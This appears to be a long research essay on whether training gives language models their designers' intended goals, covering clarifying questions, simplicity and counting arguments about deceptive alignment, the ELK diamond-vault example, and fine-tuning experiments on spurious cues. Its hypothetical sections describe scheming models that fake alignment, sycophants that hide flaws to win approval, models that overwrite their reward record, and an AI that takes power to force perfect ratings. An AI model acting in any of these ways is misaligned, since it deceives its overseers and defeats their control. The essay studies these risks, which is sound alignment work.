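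Two rules fit all ten examples: "ask for whatever you don't know" and "ask at least one question before answering". An expression without unknowns would have distinguished between them, but the prompt didn't include one. Gopher could do the sum, and the prompt had told it what to do, but its behaviour still fitted the second, unintended rule. Asking questions normally looks like a sign of attention to what the user wants, but here it was the misgeneralized goal.

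The experiment gave Gopher ten examples in a prompt, which doesn't change the model as training does, and Gopher may only have been continuing the pattern of a dialogue. Shah and colleagues also designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralization, so the result shows that misgeneralization can happen but not how often it does.

Rewarding questions during training could produce the same habit. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the language model Qwen3 32B to ask for help. A question about a real gap earned 0.3 points, and an irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. At the end of each task, the model also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training, it found more gaps with fewer wasted questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

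They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. The transfer between domains supports this, but every task in their collection contained at least three gaps, so there was always something to ask about, as in Gopher's examples. The penalty discouraged pointless questions, but the training never included a task where the model should have asked nothing.

*It Depends* (2025), which trained a model to handle ambiguous references, hints at the same danger when it recommends adding more examples to "encourage direct answers where appropriate". The genie coefficient would need a similar safeguard, since a model could otherwise avoid every misreading by "drowning the user in clarifying questions".

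A better training signal is how the conversation goes after the question. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) has simulated users reply to the model's questions, and rates a direct answer above a question unless the question leads to a better result. *CollabLLM* (2025) likewise rewards a response based on how simulated later turns go.

Such training can improve the quality of a model's questions as well as their number. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found, in a study with human participants, that a trained assistant got closer to the desired result than the untrained version. The trained assistant also asked fewer yes-or-no questions and used about half as much text, including its internal reasoning.

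### Choosing the examples that reveal the task

A clarifying question usually settles only one request. A model would gain more from finding the examples that show which task people want it to learn. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested whether pretraining makes such examples easier for a model to find.

One of their datasets tested whether a model could tell land birds from water birds in pictures. In training, 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background of land or water, so a model could do well by classifying the background instead of the bird. The researchers first trained an image model on a small set of labelled pictures. The model then selected the pictures it was least confident about from a larger unlabelled set. The researchers supplied labels for those, trained the model again, and repeated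 the process.

The pretrained model selected an unusually large number of birds on the wrong background, which are the examples that show whether the label depends on the bird or the background. With randomly chosen pictures, it needed five times as many labels to reach the same accuracy. That was the best of four results. On the other datasets, which included product reviews and wildlife photographs, random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels. Image models without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their own examples, and sometimes did worse.

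Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already taught the model to represent birds and backgrounds separately, so a picture where they conflicted would leave it uncertain. This is early evidence for part of the hopeful argument, because prior knowledge made it easier to find examples where a spurious cue gives the wrong answer. But the model had learned about backgrounds as well as birds, and it needed the labels to learn which mattered. It also chose pictures by a rule the researchers had written, so the result doesn't show that it was trying to discover their intention.

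Later researchers have applied a similar idea to conversation. Some methods choose the question whose answer should most reduce the assistant's uncertainty about what the user intends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that an answer can reduce uncertainty without changing what the assistant should do. They instead estimate a question's value, as does *Value of Information* (2026). On this approach, an assistant should ask only if the answer is likely to improve its action enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

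Suppose Alice's assistant assigns a 70% chance to her wanting a restaurant and a 30% chance to her wanting a video call. The right booking is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one is worth nothing, so booking a restaurant straight away is worth 7 points on average. Asking first guarantees the right booking, so it makes sense if the time and annoyance of the question take away less than 3 points. If she can correct a wrong booking and lose only 1 point, booking straight away is worth 9.7 points on average, and asking makes sense only if the question takes away less than 0.3 points.

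Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that makes this kind of estimate by having a language model generate possible intentions and replies. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions. It also asked roughly one-fifth as many questions. A model may therefore have much of the knowledge needed to ask good questions but need a separate procedure to use it.

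### What a clarifying question proves

A model might ask a sensible clarifying question because its goal is to do what the user meant. It might also ask because training rewarded the habit, or because it imitates the people in its pretraining data, who often ask such questions. A model trained on users' approval might ask to gain that approval.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people answers to everyday planning problems, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. They accepted 52% of the flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the group that got no questions. They also spent less time reviewing the answers (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and reported greater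 satisfaction.

Asking about part of a plan even seemed to make participants more likely to miss mistakes in that part. They accepted 60% of the answers with a flaw in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43% of those with a flaw elsewhere. The answers did respect the preferences that participants had expressed, so some of the effect may come from this personalization rather than from the questions themselves. Either way, training on approval could reward a model for asking questions even when its final answer is wrong.

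To test why a model asks clarifying questions, researchers could vary whether the answer is useful and whether asking lowers the model's score. They could start with requests that leave nothing out, like Gopher's 6 + 2, where a model that asks out of habit will tend to ask anyway. Next, they would use requests with a real gap that the model has already shown it can notice, and tell the model that an automatic grader deducts points for every question and can't detect a wrong guess. A model that asks to raise its score should now guess. If its goal is to do what the user meant, it should still ask whenever a wrong guess would be worse for the user than having to answer a question.

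If the developers introduced the penalty for asking because users dislike interruptions, they may intend the model to guess. The test would therefore have to make clear that the developers want the model to ask and that the grader is at fault. Researchers could adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 to a case where the grader penalizes questions that the developers want the model to ask.

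Imitation is harder to rule out, because people also consider the consequences when deciding whether to ask. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models people as weighing the regret they would expect from a wrong action against the burden of asking. A language model that copied people well would therefore also ask more when mistakes are more serious. A test to distinguish imitation from a goal of the model's own would need situations where human habits are a poor guide, such as a system in which the assistant can undo any mistake instantly and with no ill effects.

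It would also help to check whether the model uses the reply. In the experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files it needed to change, was told, and then searched the code for them anyway.

The closest existing result comes from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who compared conversations that ended with the assistant's answer with conversations in which users could correct it. Being able to correct an answer makes clarifying questions less valuable, as in the example of Alice's booking. With a small Llama model, their own method asked less when users could correct the answer, but all the others asked more. This suggests that the other methods didn't account for a question's value to the user, although the model may have been too weak to do so.

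A model that kept asking clarifying questions even when this lowered its score might still have a goal other than doing what its designers intend. A deceptively aligned model that recognised the test would also have reason to ask and accept the lower score.

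## Whether the intended goal is simpler than its rivals

A model that can usually tell what people want has the knowledge it needs to form the intended goal. But the second premise of the hopeful argument, that a concept the model already has is easy to turn into a goal, also applies to rival goals it understands, such as pleasing its raters. For training to produce the intended goal instead, that goal would have to be simpler than its rivals or easier to learn in some other way.

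### What "simple" means

In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith complains that people who argue from simplicity rarely say which kind they mean. One kind is program length, by which a network's algorithm is simpler if it can be written as a shorter program in a language such as Python. The length depends on the language, but switching languages only adds a constant, because a program in any language can begin with code that imitates any other. Theorists often ignore the constant, but Carlsmith isn't sure that they can do so here. A constant of a few hundred bits would outweigh a difference of ten bits between two goals.

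Another way to measure simplicity is to count the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, that the algorithm uses. Carlsmith prefers this measure because parameters are a resource that training actually has to work with. A network that does one job with fewer parameters has more left for other jobs, so it may earn more reward.

People sometimes call a hypothesis simple when they only mean that it was likely to begin with. If a town has a thousand equally likely suspects, "the murderer is a man" needs less evidence than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. Calling a goal simple in this sense can't explain why training would select it, because that only restates that training is likely to select it.

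Salience is different from all of these. A goal is salient if the thing it refers to keeps coming up in training. Carlsmith imagines that "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model with a complete understanding of the world. If training selected for simplicity alone, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting hydrogen, which had nothing to do with its training. He doubts that this would happen. If salience does make a goal easier to acquire, it helps the intended goal, but it helps reward just as much, since reward is involved in every update. (Extractability, or how easily a feature can be read off a model's internal representations, is a related property that researchers can measure.)

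There is evidence that training favours simple functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports work by Mingard and colleagues which found that, when a network's parameters are chosen at random, the probability of getting a particular function can fall roughly exponentially as the function's complexity rises. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small, a common practice, already strongly favours short programs.

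*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* extends the argument from functions to goals using a space with three parameters. A goal that fixes one parameter fills a surface in that space, while a goal that fixes two fills only a line, so training is more likely to find the first. In one of the paper's examples, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and shields protect it from them. After training in short games full of monsters, the agent kept collecting shields when no monsters were left. "Collect shields and apples" does look simpler than "collect apples, and shields while there are monsters", but it is an untested guess that this explains the agent's behavior.

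The theory behind such guesses is also incomplete. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory proves a link between generalization and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but newer accounts rely on the simplicity of individual models and have no such proof. Carlsmith adds that a preference for simplicity may help a network predict the world because real patterns tend to be simple, but this reasoning may not apply to goals, since there is no true goal in the world for a simple goal to match.

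### Representing a concept and pointing at it

Although human values are complicated, Carlsmith roughly estimates that a goal involving them would take up very little of a large model. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most about a million parameters. A rival goal that took a single parameter would use at most 999,999 fewer, or about a millionth of the model.

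Even that saving disappears if the model needs the concept anyway. A model that only pretends to be honest, for example, still has to know what honesty is. The comparison then depends on how many extra parameters the model needs to use a concept it already has as its goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but it isn't obvious that a person who understands both needs more parameters to pursue one than the other.

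The two quantities might be related. Carlsmith imagines a model that stores its concepts in a numbered database, with the simplest first. Pleasure is at position 15, which takes 4 bits to write in binary, and wabi-sabi is at position 125,355, which takes 17. A goal of the form "pursue whatever is stored at this position" is therefore 13 bits longer for wabi-sabi. Carlsmith puts the goal that the designers specified at 12,634 and reward at 35,364, which take 14 and 16 bits. If at least one goal that would motivate deception is among the first hundred concepts, its position takes at most 7 bits.

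Carlsmith then estimates how large such differences could be. If the model has 2<sup>50</sup> concepts that could become goals, or about a million billion, each can have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the intended goal has a pointer of average length and each bit takes one parameter, even a rival with a pointer that needed no bits would use at most 50 fewer parameters, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

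This is a good argument that capacity won't decide the matter, but it doesn't show that 50 bits are negligible in every sense. If training favours simple goals because they free parameters for other uses, 50 parameters will hardly affect the result. But if the chance of reaching a goal halves with each extra bit, as the exponential pattern in random networks might suggest, the odds against a goal that needs 50 more bits than its rival are about a million billion to one. Nobody has shown that goals in trained language models follow that pattern.

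The estimate also assumes that the intended goal is a single entry in the database, and Carlsmith warns against relying too heavily on the database picture. "Do what the designers intend" might be one entry. But if the model has to build the goal from following instructions, avoiding harm and staying open to correction, it needs several pointers and a way to resolve conflicts between them.

### Two accounts of how training chooses

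In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that training favours deceptive alignment over the intended goal. He compares internal, corrigible and deceptive alignment in models that fully understand the training objective, first assuming that the path training takes affects the resulting model, then assuming that it doesn't.

There is evidence both that the course of training affects what a model ends up learning and that it doesn't. Copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned on the same data sometimes behaved very differently on new tasks. On the other hand, small networks trained on arithmetic can go a long time without making apparent progress and then learn exactly the right algorithm, as if the earlier training had made no difference.

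If the route training takes matters, each change has to improve the score soon. A model starts with rough stand-ins for the objective, such as a faulty coin detector. Training could perfect them, but the gains shrink as they improve, and the model will probably understand how it is being trained before they are perfect. Training could instead replace them with a pointer to the model's own understanding of the objective, but it is hard to make the pointer refer to the right thing. "Whatever this person says" and "whatever Bob, the head of the company, says" may agree for a long time before a case arises where they differ. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which isn't always its mother.

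He thinks deception needs a much smaller change. Training only has to extend a proxy goal into the future, so that the model's goal is to get coins indefinitely rather than only in the current game. A model that understands training will then work out that it should behave well for now.

If training reaches the same solution whatever path it takes, the outcome depends on how simple and how fast each possible solution is. Hubinger assumes that all three kinds of model have the same world model and the same way of planning, and differ only in their goals. An internally aligned model must encode the whole objective. A corrigibly aligned one needs a pointer that picks out the right thing in every case. A deceptive one needs only the simplest long-term goal available, such as making paperclips, so its advantage in simplicity grows as the objective gets more complicated.

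The deceptive model is slower because it has to reason from its goal of making paperclips to good behaviour each time. Hubinger doesn't expect this to help much. The smallest networks that can fit their training data tend to generalize badly, so he predicts developers will move away from favouring speed.

He concludes that deception is the more likely outcome on both accounts, but doesn't know by how much. If the intended goal is only 10 bits behind, a modest change to training might be enough, while a gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamental redesign.

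One reader commenting on *How likely is deceptive alignment?* found a gap in the simplicity comparison. A deceptive model has to plan to do well on the training objective, so it needs a pointer to that objective. A model with the intended goal could use the same pointer as its goal. So either the deceptive model needs a more complicated world model, or the intended goal adds about as little complexity as a goal of making paperclips, which also only requires pointing to a concept. The reader also doubted that goals are easy to extend into the future. For example, "start wrapping up" is a useful goal near the end of a task but has no obvious long-term version.

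Hubinger had already answered a similar question by saying that a deceptive model can work out what training rewards while it runs, which takes time but no extra parameters. A corrigibly aligned model could do the same, so this doesn't make the deceptive model simpler. His argument about the path training takes holds up better, because a deceptive model adjusts its behaviour whenever it learns more about what training rewards, while a model that tries to do what the wrong person wants has no reason to change.

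Carlsmith adds that the reasoning behind deception may need its own parameters. He thinks deceptive models can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be quite small. With the shared pointer, the intended goal is as simple as its rivals or slightly less so.

### Whether the number of wrong goals matters

Part of Hubinger's argument is that there is roughly one way to have exactly the goal the designers want, while a great many other goals would give a model reason to pretend to have that goal. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form of this argument, which is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely.

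Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize at all. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to answer every pair while agreeing with those 992 examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those ways get most other sums wrong. Yet networks trained on such problems do generalize.

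Training can also reach solutions that generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing poorly on examples outside the training set, and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids these solutions even though they are often close to the good ones.

Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a mistake to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, since even dice land on each face equally often only because people make them that way. They put the chance that future AI will spontaneously become deceptive at perhaps 0.1% or less. They also reject the argument from simplicity, partly because "simple" may just mean "likely", and partly because the argument seems to imply false conclusions. A network that gave the same answer to every question outside its training set would be very simple on those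 questions, but training doesn't produce such networks.

Carlsmith defends counting as a way to reason when there is little else to go on. If Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it is sensible to think he probably ate at a Chinese one, even after learning that he once chose golf in a city full of cinemas. Carlsmith accepts that the success of neural networks shows that training favors some properties, but he asks which ones, and whether deceptive models lack them. If training favors simplicity, it is still an open question which goals are simple. He also finds the parody of the simplicity argument unconvincing, because a network that fits its training data and then switches to something quite different isn't simple.

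Belrose and Pope are right about raw counts. A count means little without an estimate of how likely each possibility is, and with those estimates it becomes an argument about what training favours. One reader of their essay pointed out that the counting and simplicity arguments then coincide, because a goal with a short specification leaves more of the network free to vary, so more networks have it. Another brought up CoinRun, where countless odd rules would fit a set of levels in which the coin had moved only a couple of percent of the time, but training didn't produce any of them.

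Belrose and Pope also doubt that there is always a fact about which of two goals a system has when both fit its behavior. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and they care whether it behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. That standard may be good enough for a frog, but an assistant is likely to meet situations where its raters are mistaken or absent, and which goal it has matters in those situations. So the few rivals that are about as simple as the intended goal and agree with it on almost every training example deserve more attention than the vast number of strange ones.

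### Approval, the score and the letter of the instruction

Hubinger borrows an analogy from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a large company and has to hire someone to run it. The candidates include saints, who want to help, schemers, who want the company for their own purposes, and sycophants, who want to please the child, follow instructions to the letter and make the business look successful. A sycophant doesn't need a secret long-term plan, so an argument that rules out schemers doesn't rule out sycophants.

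The sycophant has several goals, which can conflict. Suppose Alice asks her assistant for the cheapest flight to Oslo. That flight is three euros cheaper than the next one but has a 19-hour layover. The designers would want the assistant to book the next cheapest flight or ask her. In training, a rater reads the assistant's final message, and a program then awards points for a high rating and a booking code.

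- **The evaluator's approval.** The goal is for whoever judges the work to think well of it. The assistant books the long flight, praises the saving and leaves out the stop.
- **The score.** The goal is a high number in the training record, however it gets there. If the assistant can write to the record, it enters full marks and books nothing.
- **The letter of the instruction.** The goal is to do exactly what the words say. The assistant books the long flight and openly mentions the stop.

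On most requests, the cheapest flight would be a reasonable one, and all four goals could lead to the same booking.

An AI can get a perfect score even when hardly anybody approves of it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI called Cakey that earns between 1 and 10 points for each cake it makes. Once Cakey is intelligent enough, it takes power and forces people to give every cake a 10.

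Knowledge makes all three goals easier to learn, including following the literal instruction, because a model has to understand the words of a request before it can act on them. All three are also salient in training. The model receives the instruction each time, and the rating determines how training changes the model. The literal instruction may even be easier to learn than the intended goal, because working out what someone meant usually starts with what they said.

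Hubinger thought a model was unlikely to care about the score itself. "The reward signal" could mean a mathematical function or the contents of some transistors, and either is awkward to describe in terms of what the model deals with every day. Designers could also change the stored number without changing the instructions, and see which the model followed. That is a good test for a model that pursues the number, but it wouldn't catch one that pursues approval, since people and their opinions are among the things a language model knows best. The grader's preferences increasingly influenced o3, but that fits either goal, so it doesn't show that o3 pursued the number itself.

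### The human simulator

Christiano and colleagues studied the choice between the truth and what a human would believe, using an imaginary vault with a diamond inside. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the vault carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. A sequence can look good because it keeps the diamond safe or because it tampers with the camera. The predictor has to represent the tampering somehow to predict the resulting video.

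The designers therefore add a reporter, a part that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also be honest about harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
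- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe, and says that.

If people make no mistakes in training, the two give identical answers there. If people do make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a pair of cases that separates the two. In one case the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show the same video. The human simulator gives the same answers in both cases. People who see only the video can't label the cases differently, so they can't train that behaviour away.

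*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the problem to a language model. If asked whether it is now completely honest, a model that says what people are likely to believe would answer yes. The reporter only answers questions, while an assistant also acts, but the rival goals are similar in both cases. The direct translator does what its designers intended, and the human simulator gives whatever answer would satisfy them.

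Whether the translator is simpler than the simulator depends on how the predictor represents the world. The translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor, whereas the simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything they see. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, the translator's rule is short. Christiano and colleagues then imagine the predictor growing, so that it represents the world as molecules, then atoms and then fields. The rule for finding out how many people are in a room gets longer at each step. The simulator's complexity depends only on how complicated people are, so it stays the same, and past some point the simulator is simpler.

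This argument reverses the second premise, because greater knowledge makes the intended behaviour more complex. It depends on the predictor's concepts drifting away from human ones. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in every possible case, so they needed only a possible counterexample, and they admit that theirs isn't very realistic. A language model learns from human writing and may keep many human concepts, which would keep the translation between its concepts and ours simple. But pretraining also teaches it to predict what people will write, so it already has much of a human simulator, and training can make it use that simulator with little added complexity too.

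Christiano and colleagues find penalizing computation more promising. The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to work out separately what a human would believe. But the simulator can take shortcuts. Suppose a thief hacks the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. People will believe the diamond is safe whatever the thief decides, so the simulator can give that answer before the predictor has computed whether the theft will happen. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever choice of training questions would still favour the translator.

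### What a handicap costs in examples

An idealized calculation shows when a difference in simplicity matters. It assumes that the probability of training selecting a goal halves for every extra bit needed to specify the goal, and rises with how well the goal fits the data.

Suppose the intended goal takes 10 more bits to specify than the goal of following a spurious cue. Before any data, the odds against the intended goal are 2<sup>10</sup> (1,024) to 1. Examples where both goals call for the same action leave these odds unchanged. When the cue is unrelated to the right action, a model with the intended goal still acts correctly, while a model that follows the cue is right only by chance, say half the time. Each such example doubles the odds of the intended goal, so ten of them make the odds even.

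| Examples where the cue fails | Odds against a cue-follower | Odds against a rival that still agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 1 to 1,024 |
| 5 | 1 to 32 | 1 to 1,024 |
| 10 | even | 1 to 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |

If 2% of the training examples discriminate, about 500 examples will include ten that do. Cancelling Carlsmith's 50 bits would take 50 discriminating examples, and cancelling Hubinger's worst case of 10,000 bits would take 10,000. A cue that is right more often takes more examples to rule out. If it gives the correct action by chance in 90% of the discriminating examples, cancelling 10 bits takes 66 such examples.

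The last column applies to any rival that produces the same behavior as the intended goal throughout training, so even a million examples would not change the odds between the two. Such rivals include the goal of a deceptively aligned model and the goal of winning approval from raters who never make mistakes.

The same calculation shows how quickly mistaken ratings can worsen the odds for the intended goal. Suppose each rating has a 5% chance of being wrong. A wrong rating then has a probability of 1 in 20 under the intended goal, but it might be nearly certain under the goal of pleasing that rater. Each such rating multiplies the odds in favour of pleasing the rater by about 20. Three of them multiply the odds by about 8,000, which outweighs twelve discriminating examples of the kind in the table.

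Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested a more general version of this trade-off in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. In their theory, the winning solution is the one with the smallest sum of description length and total prediction error across the examples. With little data, description length makes up most of that sum, so a crude but simple solution wins. As examples accumulate, a more accurate solution can reduce the total error by enough to offset its longer description. They estimate description length from the extra prediction error a network builds up while learning the solution, so by "simple" they mean quick to learn.

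The researchers trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one set of experiments, the digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the digit's shape when they had more. In another set, each picture carried a small watermark from a collection of random patterns. Networks had to memorize a lot to use the watermarks, but could then predict the training labels better than from shape alone. With enough data, they switched from shape to watermarks and became less reliable in new conditions. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

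These were image networks trained from scratch, with cues the researchers could separate cleanly, and the networks shifted gradually. But the watermarks resemble a rater's habits, which are complicated to learn but predict the ratings better than the quality of the work does. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the data a network needs to reach complex solutions. They had the reliable solution in mind, but a model that already understands its raters should also need less data to start working for their approval.

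## What fine-tuning picks up when the target competes with a spurious cue

Researchers can't yet measure how many bits a goal takes up in a language model, which limits arguments about simplicity. But they can test the third premise of the hopeful argument, that training tends to settle on whatever is simple to encode and already represented in the model. They build tasks with a target feature, which always determines the correct label, and a spurious cue, which usually accompanies it. They then fine-tune a model and see which feature it follows on examples where the two predict different labels.

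McCoy and colleagues found that a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with this overlap were implications, and the other 10% were counterexamples. Other researchers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy, so the model already contained the information needed to tell these cases apart. This prompted Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) to ask, in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, why a model would rely on a weaker feature when it already represents a better one.

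### Measuring extractability

Their answer depends on extractability, which is how easily a feature can be detected from a model's representations. Researchers measure it with a probe, a classifier trained to detect the feature. The probe's final accuracy is a poor measure of extractability because a probe might learn to detect both whether a sentence contains the word "dog" and whether "dog" is the subject of "run", even though the first is much easier. Probes can also memorize their training examples, as *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) points out.

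Lovering and colleagues used a measure called minimum description length, which reflects the effort needed to extract a feature as well as the accuracy achieved. Imagine a sender and a receiver who have the same sentences and the same pretrained model, but only the sender knows which sentences contain the feature. The sender must transmit those yes-or-no labels in as few bits as possible. The first batch takes one bit per label. Both sides then train a copy of the model on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the model gave probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, which is about 0.015 bits at 99%, one bit at 50% and 3.3 bits at 10%. They then train again on the longer list and repeat the process until all the labels are sent. If the model learns the feature from a few labels, the later ones need very few bits and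 the total stays small.

The target's relative extractability is the cue's description length divided by the target's. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract than the cue.

Lovering and colleagues let the whole model change while it learned the feature, so their measure is close to how quickly the model would learn that feature if it were the only one available. That makes it a natural predictor of what fine-tuning will do, but not a pure measure of what pretraining left in the model. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) also notes that probing in general has attracted "extensive criticism" because it can give paradoxical results.

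The other quantity to control is the share of discriminating examples. Lovering and colleagues started with training sets in which half the examples had both the target and the cue and half had neither, so a model could get every label right by following either feature. They then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the examples with ones that had only the cue, where following the cue would give the wrong label.

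### Results from supervised fine-tuning

In a first test, a small network without pretraining classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious cue was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its 200,000 training examples contained the cue without the target. A second target, whether the first and last numbers matched, had a description length about a thousand times the cue's, and the network kept relying on the cue even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

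The main experiments used pretrained models, including BERT, T5 and GPT-2, and 20 pairs of features from English grammar. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the cue was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but doesn't change the cue.

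For each pair of target and cue, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of cue-only examples at which the model became almost perfect. That share tended to be smaller when the target was easier to extract relative to the cue. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When the target was easier to extract than the cue, T5 learned to follow the target even without any cue-only examples.

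BERT and T5 could learn every target almost perfectly when there was no competing cue. So in the failures, an easier feature had in effect hidden a target that the models were able to represent. This supports the third premise, but in a form that favours neither the target nor the cue, because fine-tuning favoured whichever feature was easier to extract. The experiments also don't show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. To test that, researchers would have to make a feature more extractable before fine-tuning and see whether the model then used it more.

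### Reinforcement learning on GPT-2

Developers shape much of a modern model's behaviour with rewards rather than labels. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with GPT-2 models up to GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). The models continued the openings of film reviews, to which the researchers had added a short prefix. A second model rewarded positive text if the prefix contained the target feature and negative text otherwise.

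The table lists their six tasks for the smaller GPT-2, from the hardest target to the easiest. The last column gives the share of cue-only training examples the model needed to earn high reward on cue-only prompts.

| Target | Cue | Relative extractability | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even number of spaces | A dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| A high rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
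| "Film" rather than "movie" | An opening "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A dollar sign, after any hash | A hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| A dollar sign, before any hash | A hash sign | 1.58 | None |
| A dash | An even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

The results suggest that, as in supervised fine-tuning, the more extractable the target is relative to the cue, the fewer discriminating examples training needs. Cruz and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-2 Large, although they used the smaller model's description lengths for that comparison. They excluded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that developers would also discard a model that had failed to learn.

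For most of the harder targets, though, adding cue-only examples did little to improve performance on prompts with the target but not the cue. Those examples teach the model that the cue isn't enough to earn a reward for positive text, but not that the target is. Every training prompt that called for positive text contained both features, so a rule such as "write something positive if the prompt opens with 'A' and mentions a film" fits all the training data.

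When the target was very hard to extract, as in the space-counting task, too many cue-only examples also caused the model's reward to drop sharply on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text every time, regardless of the target.

### What models make of ambiguous examples

A prompt can be as ambiguous as a training set. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 examples whose labels could be predicted equally well from either of two features. In one case, the texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. They then asked the models to label texts such as positive restaurant reviews, where sentiment and subject point to different labels.

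The original GPT-3 and a version that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions both strongly favored sentiment over features such as length, punctuation or the presence of the word "food". When the task was to compare two texts, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another, the original tended to rely on shallow features like shared words, while the instruction-trained version relied on meaning. Neither version showed a clear preference with comments that might be toxic.

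The version trained to follow instructions preferred meaningful features to shallow ones, which at first seems to support the hopeful argument. But Si and colleagues also tried to make the models use the other feature, as a user might want. They added instructions, explanations or descriptive labels, or replaced half the examples with ones that only the other feature could explain. On average, each of these helped the instruction-trained version considerably, but none consistently overcame a strong existing preference. The model could keep sorting reviews by sentiment even when the instructions and examples pointed to punctuation.

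So the model was strongly biased toward what people usually want from a set of labelled reviews, and that bias could override evidence of what this user wanted. Such a bias would help designers with ordinary intentions, but it would compete with the intended goal when designers want something unusual. Si and colleagues add that the measure of extractability isn't straightforward to apply to prompting, so their results can't confirm the rule directly.

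More reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model find the right feature. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted students' grades from data that included irrelevant details. When the researchers controlled the length of the reasoning and gave no examples, Claude Opus 4 and several other models made worse predictions the longer they reasoned. Most models showed no clear trend when they chose the length themselves.

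### Planted cues in larger models

GPT-2 and BERT are tiny by current standards. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers planted a cue in the training of larger models. Most of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

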